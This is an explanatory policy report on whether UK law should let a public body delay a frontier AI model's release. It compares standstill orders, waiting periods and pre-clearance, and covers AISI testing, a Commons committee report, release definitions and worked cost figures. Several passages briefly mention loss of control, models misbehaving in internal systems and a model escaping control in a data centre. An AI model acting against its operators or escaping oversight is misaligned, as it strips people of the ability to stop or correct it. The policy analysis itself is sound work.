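# Standstill and pre-clearance powers to delay a frontier AI model's release in the UK

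## Why a power to delay an AI release is under discussion in the UK

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise medical research or search a computer network for weaknesses, depending on what the user asks for. A few companies build such models, most of them American or Chinese. Each company decides when to launch its models in the UK, and no British statute lets a public body order it to wait while someone checks whether a model is dangerous.

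A UK law could create a hold, which is a legally binding delay to an AI model's release while a public body reviews it. The law could give an official a standstill power to hold a particular release, or it could require pre-clearance, under which no covered model could be released until a public body had approved it.

The British debate in the autumn of 2026 focused on two potential risks of AI, cyber attacks and loss of control, which means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also read them part of a letter in which government scientists warned, while stressing their uncertainty, that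 "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that researchers still disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are.

### What the AI Security Institute does before a launch

The scientists who wrote that letter work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 12 October. Before launching a model, a developer gives AISI access to it. AISI staff then measure what the model can do in dangerous fields and test its safeguards against misuse. Narayan confirmed that they were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Another ministerial answer, transcribed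 by Westminster Brief, described AISI as one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example.

The UK government's access to AI models before release depends on the companies' consent. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access", in talks that ran from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. The government kept its access, but it would not have needed these talks if it had a legal right to test models, and the next round could fail.

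AISI also has no power over what happens after its tests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, Narayan (2026) described its role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. Narayan also said that the British approach is to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loans answers to the financial regulators, and a firm that puts AI into a medical device answers to the medicines regulator. The company that trained the underlying model may never deal with a regulator that decides whether the model should be on sale at all. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, criticised this arrangement in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms and that no single body co-ordinates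 them. It also complained that the law does not target the companies that create and shape the systems, and argued that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

### The Commons committee's proposal

The most direct call for a power to stop a model came two months later from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department. The committee had opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October. Its first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs put that testimony directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and senior officials.

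The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the resulting report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It praised AISI's work as invaluable but said it falls short because AISI "is not a regulator" and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about incidents. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

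The committee listed ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Three of them bear directly on a hold.

- Gap V is the absence of safety evidence before release. A developer may test its model thoroughly and publish the results, and several do, but British law does not make the launch depend on it.
- Gap VII is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee's heading for this part of the report is "Power to stop".
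- Gap VIII is the weakness of safeguards for irreversible release, where the committee wants stronger ones. The obvious example is a model with open weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and once a developer has published them for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The committee noted that Chinese developers in particular are producing more models of this kind, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

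These gaps need different remedies, and closing one would leave the others open. A duty to produce safety evidence does not delay a release if the developer can file the evidence and launch the next day. It causes a delay only if somebody must read the evidence and agree before the launch. A power to "halt deployment" could likewise mean withdrawing a model that is already on the market rather than preventing its release. That difference may be tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the company can switch off access, but an order that arrives the day after open weights are published would have very little effect.

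Two other gaps in the list affect the design of a hold. Gap II is the lack of a statutory right of access to models. An authority that cannot examine a model has little basis for delaying its release. Gap I is the lack of an official definition of acceptable risk. Without one, a developer could not know in advance what finding would trigger a hold, and a court would struggle to decide whether the finding justified it.

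The committee acknowledged that British law has limited reach because firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models. Its report calls for both domestic legislation and an international convention on AI safety. HC 689 also has no legal force, since only Parliament can pass the laws a select committee recommends. By convention the government has two months to reply, so its answer would be due in mid-January 2027. On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for international agreement, including that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told the Prime Minister that they echoed its report. Burnham proposed no domestic power to stop a release. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that Burnham had asked the companies to be transparent and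 was "offering" them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation.

### The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

One bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is relevant to frontier AI. It would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on operators of essential services such as energy, health and water. The Prime Minister's Office said the bill would also cover data centres and managed IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the version a minister outlined to MPs in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the Secretary of State could add sectors later and issue directions on grounds of national security.

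The government put forward an AI amendment to this bill on 19 October. The minister, Narayan, had signalled it a week earlier, speaking of identifying near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations and learning from AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Much of the detail will therefore be in regulations that ministers have not yet written.

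Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for UnHerd. Smith argued that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. A foreign developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier", Smith wrote, if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little opportunity for scrutiny.

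Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not create a hold, because it would not make it unlawful to launch a model while tests were still running. Powers to inspect and to demand tests would fill part of the committee's second gap, on access to models. The supplier route is also poorly suited to delaying a launch, because a developer becomes a supplier to an energy company once the company is using its model, and by then the model has normally been released. The position is less clear for a developer already in scope because of an earlier model. Regulations might conceivably require it to test a successor before supplying it to essential services, which could slow a launch in practice. The power to issue national security directions might also reach such a developer, although a minister who used a law about the security of essential services to stop a general product launch could expect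 a court challenge.

Some peers wanted AISI itself to have legal powers. UK Parliament lists an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, that refers to a new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute. Those powers would make AISI a regulator, which it is not today.

The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it. The Office also promised one more amendment, which would commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

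### The Human Rights Act and judicial review

Any hold that Parliament did create would operate under two general constraints on public power in Britain.

The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people and companies rely in British courts on the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that is separate from the European Union and still binds the UK. Section 6 of the Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. Ministers and regulators are public authorities, so an order to delay a model's release would have to respect the developer's rights, including the peaceful enjoyment of possessions under Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1). This duty does not apply where an Act of Parliament leaves the authority no choice. The courts first try to read such an Act in a way that fits the Convention. If they cannot, a higher court may make a declaration of incompatibility,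 a formal finding that the statute breaches Convention rights. The statute stays in force, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to change it. A developer could therefore defeat a particular order in a British court, but it could not have the Act behind the order struck down.

Judicial review is the procedure for asking a court whether a public body has acted lawfully. In England and Wales the claim goes to the High Court. The claimant needs the court's permission to proceed and must apply promptly, normally within three months at most. The judge asks whether the body had the power it used, whether it acted fairly and whether its decision was rational. If the decision limits a Convention right, the judge also considers proportionality, which means asking whether the aim justifies the limit and whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. Judges do not normally decide whether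 a model is dangerous. If they find the decision unlawful, they can quash it, and the public body may then make a new, lawful decision. If a minister ordered a developer to delay a launch today, a court would probably find that the minister had no power to do so.

### A launch in ten days

A hypothetical case shows the limits of the present arrangements. A US company plans to launch a new model worldwide in ten days. It has given AISI access under the voluntary arrangement, and AISI's tests suggest that the model gives serious help with cyber attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting weaknesses that its user could not have found alone. The company disagrees with that assessment and will not delay the launch.

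AISI can explain its findings to the company and brief ministers. Ministers can call the chief executive, as Burnham did with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November, and they can raise it with Washington. The National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals and energy companies to prepare. Any of this might persuade the company to delay, but if it does not, the company can lawfully launch the model on the tenth day. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not change that even if it were already in force, unless ministers used it well beyond its apparent purpose.

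Whether the company ought to wait is less clear. AISI's tests suggest a danger but do not prove one, and the company may know its safeguards better than an outside tester with brief access. Defenders can also use the skills that help attackers. Narayan reported that two government pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. A mistaken hold would lose the company sales and could keep a useful tool from the people who defend British networks. But if AISI is right, criminals could have the model on launch day, and withdrawing it later would not undo the attacks they had already made. Because the launch is worldwide, a British order might keep the model only from customers in Britain, while attackers abroad used it against British targets.

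## A case-by-case stop order compared with compulsory prior approval

A standstill power would let a minister or regulator order the US company that plans to launch in ten days to delay that launch for a set time. Without an order, the launch would stay lawful, as would every other developer's.

Pre-clearance starts from the opposite position: the company could not lawfully launch on the tenth day unless it already had an approval.

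A waiting period is a middle option between a case-by-case stop order and compulsory prior approval. The developer must notify the authority of a planned release and then wait a fixed time, perhaps 15 days. During that time the authority can call the case in, which means starting a full review and extending the hold. If it does nothing, the release becomes lawful when the time runs out. American drug law once worked roughly this way. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, a 1938 Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

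| | Standstill power | Waiting period | Pre-clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the authority does nothing | Release is lawful | Release becomes lawful when the period ends | Release stays unlawful |
| Who must produce evidence | The authority, to justify an order | The developer, to notify; the authority, to extend the hold | The developer, to win approval |
| Standard | Reason to suspect serious harm | Reason to look further, then a stricter test for a longer hold | Proof that the model is acceptably safe |
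| Caseload | The cases the authority picks | A short look at every covered release and a full review of some | A full review of every covered release |
| A model nobody notified | Lawful to release unless the authority finds out and makes an order | Unlawful to release; the authority can call it in or penalise the developer | Unlawful to release; the authority can penalise the developer |

Only the first row follows strictly from the definitions. The others describe the usual design, which Parliament could change. For instance, it could give the holder of a standstill power a right to demand the developer's test results. It could also add deemed approval to a pre-clearance law, so that an application succeeds if the authority misses its deadline. Pre-clearance would then work much like a long waiting period.

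The last row is more complicated than it looks, because a developer may fail to give notice of a model because the law does not cover it. Most proposals define coverage partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and adds a test of the company's revenue or research spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, sets it at 10^26. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns against relying on the compute used in the first stage of training, since later training and the computing power a model uses while running now matter more. The *FRONTIER Act* partly addresses this by counting later training as well.

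Under either a waiting period or pre-clearance, a dangerous model below the threshold could therefore go on sale unchecked. A standstill power that covered any model could still stop it, provided somebody told the authority in time. Parliament would have reason to include such a power even if it chose pre-clearance for the largest models.

### Proposals to license frontier models since 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, set out much of the case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They contrasted a regulator that punishes breaches after the fact with a licence that a developer must obtain before widely deploying a model. They added that a deployment licence might come too late, because thieves could steal a model before launch and developers often use their models internally first. Even so, they would have reserved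 licensing for the riskiest activities and thought it potentially excessive for the models of 2023. They also wanted safety standards and expert regulators in place first, and warned that hasty rules could become fixed while the technology changed.

Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts to compare AI models with medical devices in the FDA's highest risk class. It recommended requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with outside audits as part of the process and the burden of proof on developers. It also found limits to the comparison, since compliance costs could favour large companies and the FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow use, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses.

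*Certified Safe* models its proposal on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree the requirements for launch and the experiments to show that the model met each one. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and calls for separate licences to train large models, to run large data centres and to build applications on a licensed model. It would make national AI safety institutes, including Britain's AISI, the regulators.

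Legislators mostly chose lighter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of American state bills with international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed while more moderate ones became law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and a year later he signed one based on published safety plans. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a regulator that would set broad duties on safety, cybersecurity and transparency and let companies decide how to meet them.

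Anthropic's Mythos model reopened the argument in April 2026. In May, a Lawfare podcast discussed a voluntary testing scheme by Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and whether licensing was eventually inevitable. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a compulsory review before release, then settled on a voluntary one in June.

The US government nevertheless held back some releases that summer. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval regimes, thought it worse than formal licensing in some respects. A regulator acting under a statute has to publish reasons, decide on technical grounds and allow appeals, whereas these companies had no public standard to meet.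 A British standstill power carries the same risk. If nobody knows what would trigger an order, a cautious developer will ask for consent before every launch, which will turn the discretionary power into pre-clearance without its procedural protections.

One option Anthropic proposed would narrow an agency's discretion by letting it act only on listed violations, rather than on its own view of the risk. These include a missing evaluation, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would have to ask a court for a remedy, though in an emergency it might impose a provisional one that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Institute for Security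 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts the plan with OpenAI's, under which an evaluator could not block a launch.

### The case for pre-clearance

The argument for pre-clearance rests on the premises that some harms are irreversible, that the developer holds the evidence, and that an authority will intervene late if it has to start the process itself.

The premise about irreversible harm is stronger for open weights than for a model its developer can withdraw, which suggests requiring approval only for some kinds of release. Delay can also do lasting harm if it keeps a model from network defenders. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article, accepts that defenders should get powerful tools early. Trusted access, meaning release to selected organisations first, could reduce this harm if the law allowed it during a hold.

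Ritchie and colleagues argue that developers are better placed than the businesses using a model to assess what it can do. Developers can also fix problems at the source, for instance by changing the training data or teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Pre-clearance gives them a reason to share what they know, because an incomplete application delays their launch. Parliament could instead order developers to hand over their test results, but a company that expects a valuable launch may prefer a fine to a damaging disclosure. A more serious objection to pre-clearance is that the regulator may come to depend on the industry's expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw this as a route to regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees.

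Under a standstill power, officials may act too late because they must learn of the launch, test the model, reach a decision and prepare to defend it in court, all before a date that the developer chooses. They will also hesitate to stop a popular product on uncertain evidence. Officials who approve products have the opposite incentive, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed, while few people will notice that a useful model arrived three months late. A waiting period solves much of the timing problem with less of this bias towards delay, since it gives officials guaranteed notice of a launch but makes them justify a longer hold.

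### The case for a discretionary power

Supporters of a standstill power argue that most releases are harmless. They say many new models are modest improvements on models already in public use, and holding them all would delay much useful software to catch a few dangerous cases. Castro (2026) similarly argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that worries about cyber attacks are legitimate but compulsory approval is the wrong response. But past releases are a poor guide to a more capable successor. Anderljung and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and testers can miss them.

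Testing capacity is also scarce. AISI has about 100 specialists, which makes it much smaller than Britain's established safety regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2023 that the Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and £140 million in revenue, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation about 700 staff and £90 million. Private testers could not easily fill the gap, since Anthropic says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended, but recruiting and training them would take time. The shortage is therefore a good reason not to begin with pre-clearance, but not to rule it out permanently.

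The remaining premise is that nobody has agreed what "safe" means for a frontier model. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, objects that AI models are not drugs. A drug company tests a product against a stated illness, but an AI model has no equivalent single purpose. The FRONTIER Act defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. That definition gives a regulator a question to answer, but no method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

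A standstill power also needs a standard, because a court could not review an order without one, but that standard can be much narrower than the one for pre-clearance. Testers can show that a model broke into a replica of a hospital's network, but it is far harder to show that no user could ever get it to do so. Pre-clearance could reduce this difficulty by allowing conditional approval. When tests find no severe risk but leave real uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues suggest allowing the launch with closer monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on sharing the weights with high-risk parties.

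### A worked example with 40 releases a year

Suppose that British law covers 40 releases a year and two of them are dangerous. The total is realistic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that the number of models above 10^25 operations would rise from 77 at the end of 2026 to 117 a year later, an increase of 40. Above 10^26 the increase would be only 23, so using the higher threshold could almost halve the caseload. The other figures in this example are illustrative assumptions.

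- A full review takes 60 days. It misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones, each of which loses another 90 days before the authority corrects the mistake.
- A quick screen sends 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones to full review.
- The waiting period is 15 days, and every developer notifies.
- Under the standstill power, the authority hears of 75% of releases in time to screen them. It then orders a hold on each model that the screen picks out.
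- Under pre-clearance, every model goes straight to full review.

With a standstill power, the authority learns of 1.5 of the two dangerous models in an average year. The screen flags 1.2 of them and the full review identifies 1.08, so 0.92 of the original two still launch. The authority also holds 2.85 harmless models for 60 days each and wrongly rejects about one in ten of those, which brings the total delay to harmless models to 197 days. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

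| Form of hold | Full reviews a year | Dangerous launches let through a year | Days of harmless delay a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Standstill power | 4 | 0.92 | 197 |
| Waiting period | 5 | 0.56 | 832 |
| Pre-clearance | 40 | 0.20 | 2,622 |

Moving from a standstill power to a waiting period stops an extra 0.36 dangerous launches a year, but delays harmless models by a total of about 1,800 days for each one stopped. Moving on to pre-clearance stops another 0.36, with about 5,000 days of delay for each, equivalent to holding 83 harmless models for 60 days. That would be a long delay to accept to stop a model that its developer could withdraw within a week, but it might be a small one compared with the harm from open weights that help people make biological weapons. Developers could reduce the delay under a waiting period or pre-clearance by filing while they were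 still preparing the launch.

The comparison between a waiting period and pre-clearance depends most on the share of dangerous models that the quick screen catches. If it caught 95% instead of 80%, pre-clearance would add about 20,000 days of delay to harmless models for each extra dangerous launch it stopped. If the screen caught only 40%, the figure would be about 1,700. Before Parliament chose, AISI could test the screen by recording what its staff concluded about each model after a few days and comparing that with their findings after a full evaluation.

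The example also assumes that reviewers would assess 40 models as well as they would assess five, which favours pre-clearance. If the heavier load raised their miss rate from 10% to 28%, pre-clearance would let through as many dangerous models as the waiting period while causing three times the delay. If the authority maintained the quality of its reviews with too few staff, a queue would form instead. An authority that could review four models at a time would finish about 24 a year, leaving 16 developers waiting at the end of the first year.

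## What counts as releasing a model

A figure of 40 releases a year depends on what counts as a release. Developers tend to open a model in stages, first to their own staff, then perhaps to a few chosen organisations, then to paying customers and the public. Some go on to publish the weights. A law that creates a hold must name the act it forbids, known as the release event. If Parliament chose a late stage, the danger might already have spread before the hold applied, but choosing an early one could stop a company from testing its own product.

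### What a later stop could undo

A new model may write software or run experiments inside the company for weeks before any outsider uses it. During that time, the weights can be stolen and the model can misbehave in the company's own systems. California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, covers both risks. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An order to stop would still work at this stage because, unless the weights had been stolen, the company would hold every copy. It would not repair damage already done, such as a flaw the model had written into software the company then sold.

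Trusted access, which developers used for several models in 2026, adds ways for a model to leak, such as a stolen password or a careless employee at one of the chosen organisations. But the developer knows who its users are and can cut them off quickly if the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer has copied the model onto a customer's machines, it needs the customer's help to cut off access.

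Many developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model while the weights stay with the developer. An attacker with an account can automate thousands of requests. The developer can close the account or withdraw the model, but the attacker keeps any malicious code the model has already produced. A rival can also train a smaller model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model will still work after the original is withdrawn. Legitimate customers build products on the API, so stopping access harms them more the later it happens.

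A public app may reach far more people than an API, but it usually gives users less control, since the app's developer chooses the tools and the standing instructions. The app therefore matters most for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, while a skilled attacker may prefer the API. Companies sometimes launch the two separately. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by four American companies, found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became available to European and American developers through the API at the same time, but that the web app reached Europe 71 days later. A British law that could delay only "public launches" could miss API releases, which worry security officials most.

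Publishing the weights is different because the developer gives up control altogether. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. Copying is also fast. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in just over two hours.

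*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but that people could still download the weights from sites such as Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The EU has had a stronger power on paper since August 2026, when its AI Office became able to order model recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A recall can shut down an API or remove a file from a website, but it cannot retrieve copies on private computers. The safeguards on irreversible release that the Commons committee called for therefore make sense only if they apply before publication.

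Releasing weights is irreversible, but it adds little risk if equally capable weights are already available. CEPS cites a Stanford finding that the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Those votes measure how much people like the answers, so the gap in dangerous abilities could be larger. CEPS expects open models to match a frontier capability after about six months. If CEPS is right, holding back one developer's weights would mainly give defenders time to prepare.

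### Definitions in existing law

The EU AI Act attaches its duties to "placing on the market", which means the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act does not generally require official approval first. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market if, for example, a company offers it through an API, as a download, in a chatbot or mobile app, or as a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. They also cover some internal use, where a company relies on the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its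 enforcement on them.

The word "first" makes this definition a poor trigger for a hold. If a developer sold early access to one British bank, it would have placed the model on the market under the EU wording, and publishing the weights a month later would not count as placing it there again. That matters less in the EU, where a developer of a high-risk model must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life. A hold has to apply at a particular moment, so a small commercial preview could trigger it and leave the wider release uncovered.

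SB 53 instead defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model to use, change, copy or build into other software. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A British law would need the same exclusion, or a developer might break the law by giving AISI its model for the tests on which the hold depends.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, but an early State Senate version used a broader one. In that version, "deploy" also covered the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have banned any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The governor then negotiated changes and signed the final amendment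 in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the replacement text, contains neither the ban nor the wider definition, but it forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles pre-clearance, but nobody has to judge the model safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

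| Act | EU AI Act, on the Commission's reading | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights | Does not count as deployment, but large developers must report on the risks |
| Trusted access | Counts if the supply is commercial | Counts unless it is mainly for development or evaluation |
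| Paid API or public app | Counts the first time | Counts |
| Publishing the weights of a model already on sale | Does not count again | Counts, but the developer must publish a new report only if it has substantially modified the model |

British product safety law contains something close to a standstill power. Under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, an authority with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach can serve a suspension notice, which bars a company from placing a product on the market or supplying it for as long as the authority needs to organise safety checks. But these rules cover products that consumers are likely to use, and their drafters had physical goods in mind. A court might well refuse to treat a model hosted on a server abroad as such a product. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item, although it lets ministers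 regulate software inside one. Product safety law could therefore cover a talking toy but not the model behind it, sold through an API.

### A draft definition and six hard cases

A British definition could borrow the third-party test from California and drop the European word "first":

> During a hold, no person may offer people in the UK use of the model, free or paid, or publish its weights where people in the UK can download them. A changed version counts as a new model if it is materially more capable, can use new tools or has weaker safeguards. Approval for one form of release does not cover a wider one. Supplying the model to AISI, or to anyone the authority approves, is not a release.

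A company might open its model only to users in the United States, while some people in Britain reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Under the draft, the company has not broken the hold because it has not offered them the model. This rule would be too lenient if the company's only barrier was a line in its terms of service. Parliament could require reasonable steps, such as blocking British internet addresses and refusing British payment cards. It could also borrow from the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. These measures would not keep out a determined attacker, and the people most likely to obey the block include those who defend British networks.

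British users might also reach the model through another company's product. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market once someone sells a system there that contains it, and holds the original developer responsible unless that developer clearly excluded the EU market. A similar British rule would give developers a reason to write the hold into their contracts with those companies.

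The draft forbids a developer from uploading weights to any site, including one hosted abroad or owned by another company, if people in Britain can download them. The EU guidelines likewise treat the developer as the provider when it uses someone else's repository. But the draft would in effect ban publication worldwide, because a file that anyone can download in France will reach Britain within hours. A rule that only required developers to block British downloads would be easier to justify but almost useless. CEPS proposes imposing duties on the sites that distribute models, which would help against a developer with no European office. It also acknowledges that files spread through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks, so a takedown order would slow copying but not stop it.

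It is harder to define when an update counts as a release. A developer may replace a model with a better-trained version under the same name, or let an existing model browse the web and run code. Under the Commission's guidelines, further development by the same company is part of the same model's life, so neither change would be a new placing on the market. SB 53 requires a fresh report for a "substantially modified" version but leaves the developer to describe how it decides what is substantial. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is more specific. It lists releasing weights, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature, where the change is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That condition is close to circular, and the bill gives officials 180 days to write the criteria.

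Whether a change triggers a hold should depend on what it lets the model do. A developer could rerun a fixed set of tests on each update and notify the authority if the scores for dangerous abilities rose by more than an agreed margin. New tools would need their own rule, because a model that scores the same on written questions can do much more once it has access to a live network. Security fixes should go ahead at once, since delaying them would leave users with the more dangerous version. Holding an update is less disruptive than holding a new model, because customers can keep using the old version.

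A different company may modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The European Commission generally treats that company as the provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the company would have to use more than 10^26, which is ten times the amount at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly changed what an open model could do.

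The draft avoids this problem by relying on capability rather than compute, but a small company may not be able to test for dangerous capabilities. If the company fine-tunes a model through the original developer's API, that developer still controls the weights and could do the testing. Nobody has that control once the weights are open. The authority should therefore test an open model before publication with its refusals trained away, as a hostile user could do.

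Finally, a developer might keep a model for its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the agents only do research inside the company, the draft does not apply. If they answer customers' questions, the company is arguably offering people the use of the model, and the Commission's test for internal processes would probably give the same result. Extending the hold to all internal use would cover the risks of theft and loss of control, but the authority would then have to review every experimental version staff wanted to try. Separate duties to secure the weights and report incidents, as in California, would suit internal use better.

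### What a UK-only hold cannot stop

Parliament can legislate about conduct abroad, although British courts presume that it has not done so unless the statute shows otherwise. Enforcing such a law is harder. A British authority can fine a company that has offices or assets in the UK, and it can act against British customers, hosting companies and app stores. It has little power over a developer with none of these, since foreign courts do not normally collect another country's regulatory fines.

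Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could forbid it to launch a model anywhere in the world while a hold was in force. New York's law has a similarly wide reach, covering any frontier model developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state. If Britain applied the same ban to every developer with a research team in London, it could also reach several American companies, but they could respond by moving those teams.

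A British hold on most American models would delay their launch only in the UK. Companies already launch country by country. GovAI found that they had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK relative to the United States, and that regulation, mainly data protection law, was the main cause of most delays and non-releases across the UK and EU. It found no such delay for the model ranked most capable at the time, so there is little evidence of how a developer would respond to a British hold on its flagship model. If AISI found the model dangerous, the company might also delay it everywhere, which it would not do over a data protection dispute.

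The protection a UK-only hold gives depends on where the harm starts. It could stop a British hospital from connecting an unreliable model to its systems, or keep an app from giving dangerous advice to millions of British users. It would do much less about cyber attacks. If one in ten of the attackers who target British networks worked from inside the UK, even a perfectly enforced hold would leave the other nine with full access to the model. A hold would do almost nothing about a pathogen that someone designed abroad with the model's help, or a model that escaped control in an American data centre.

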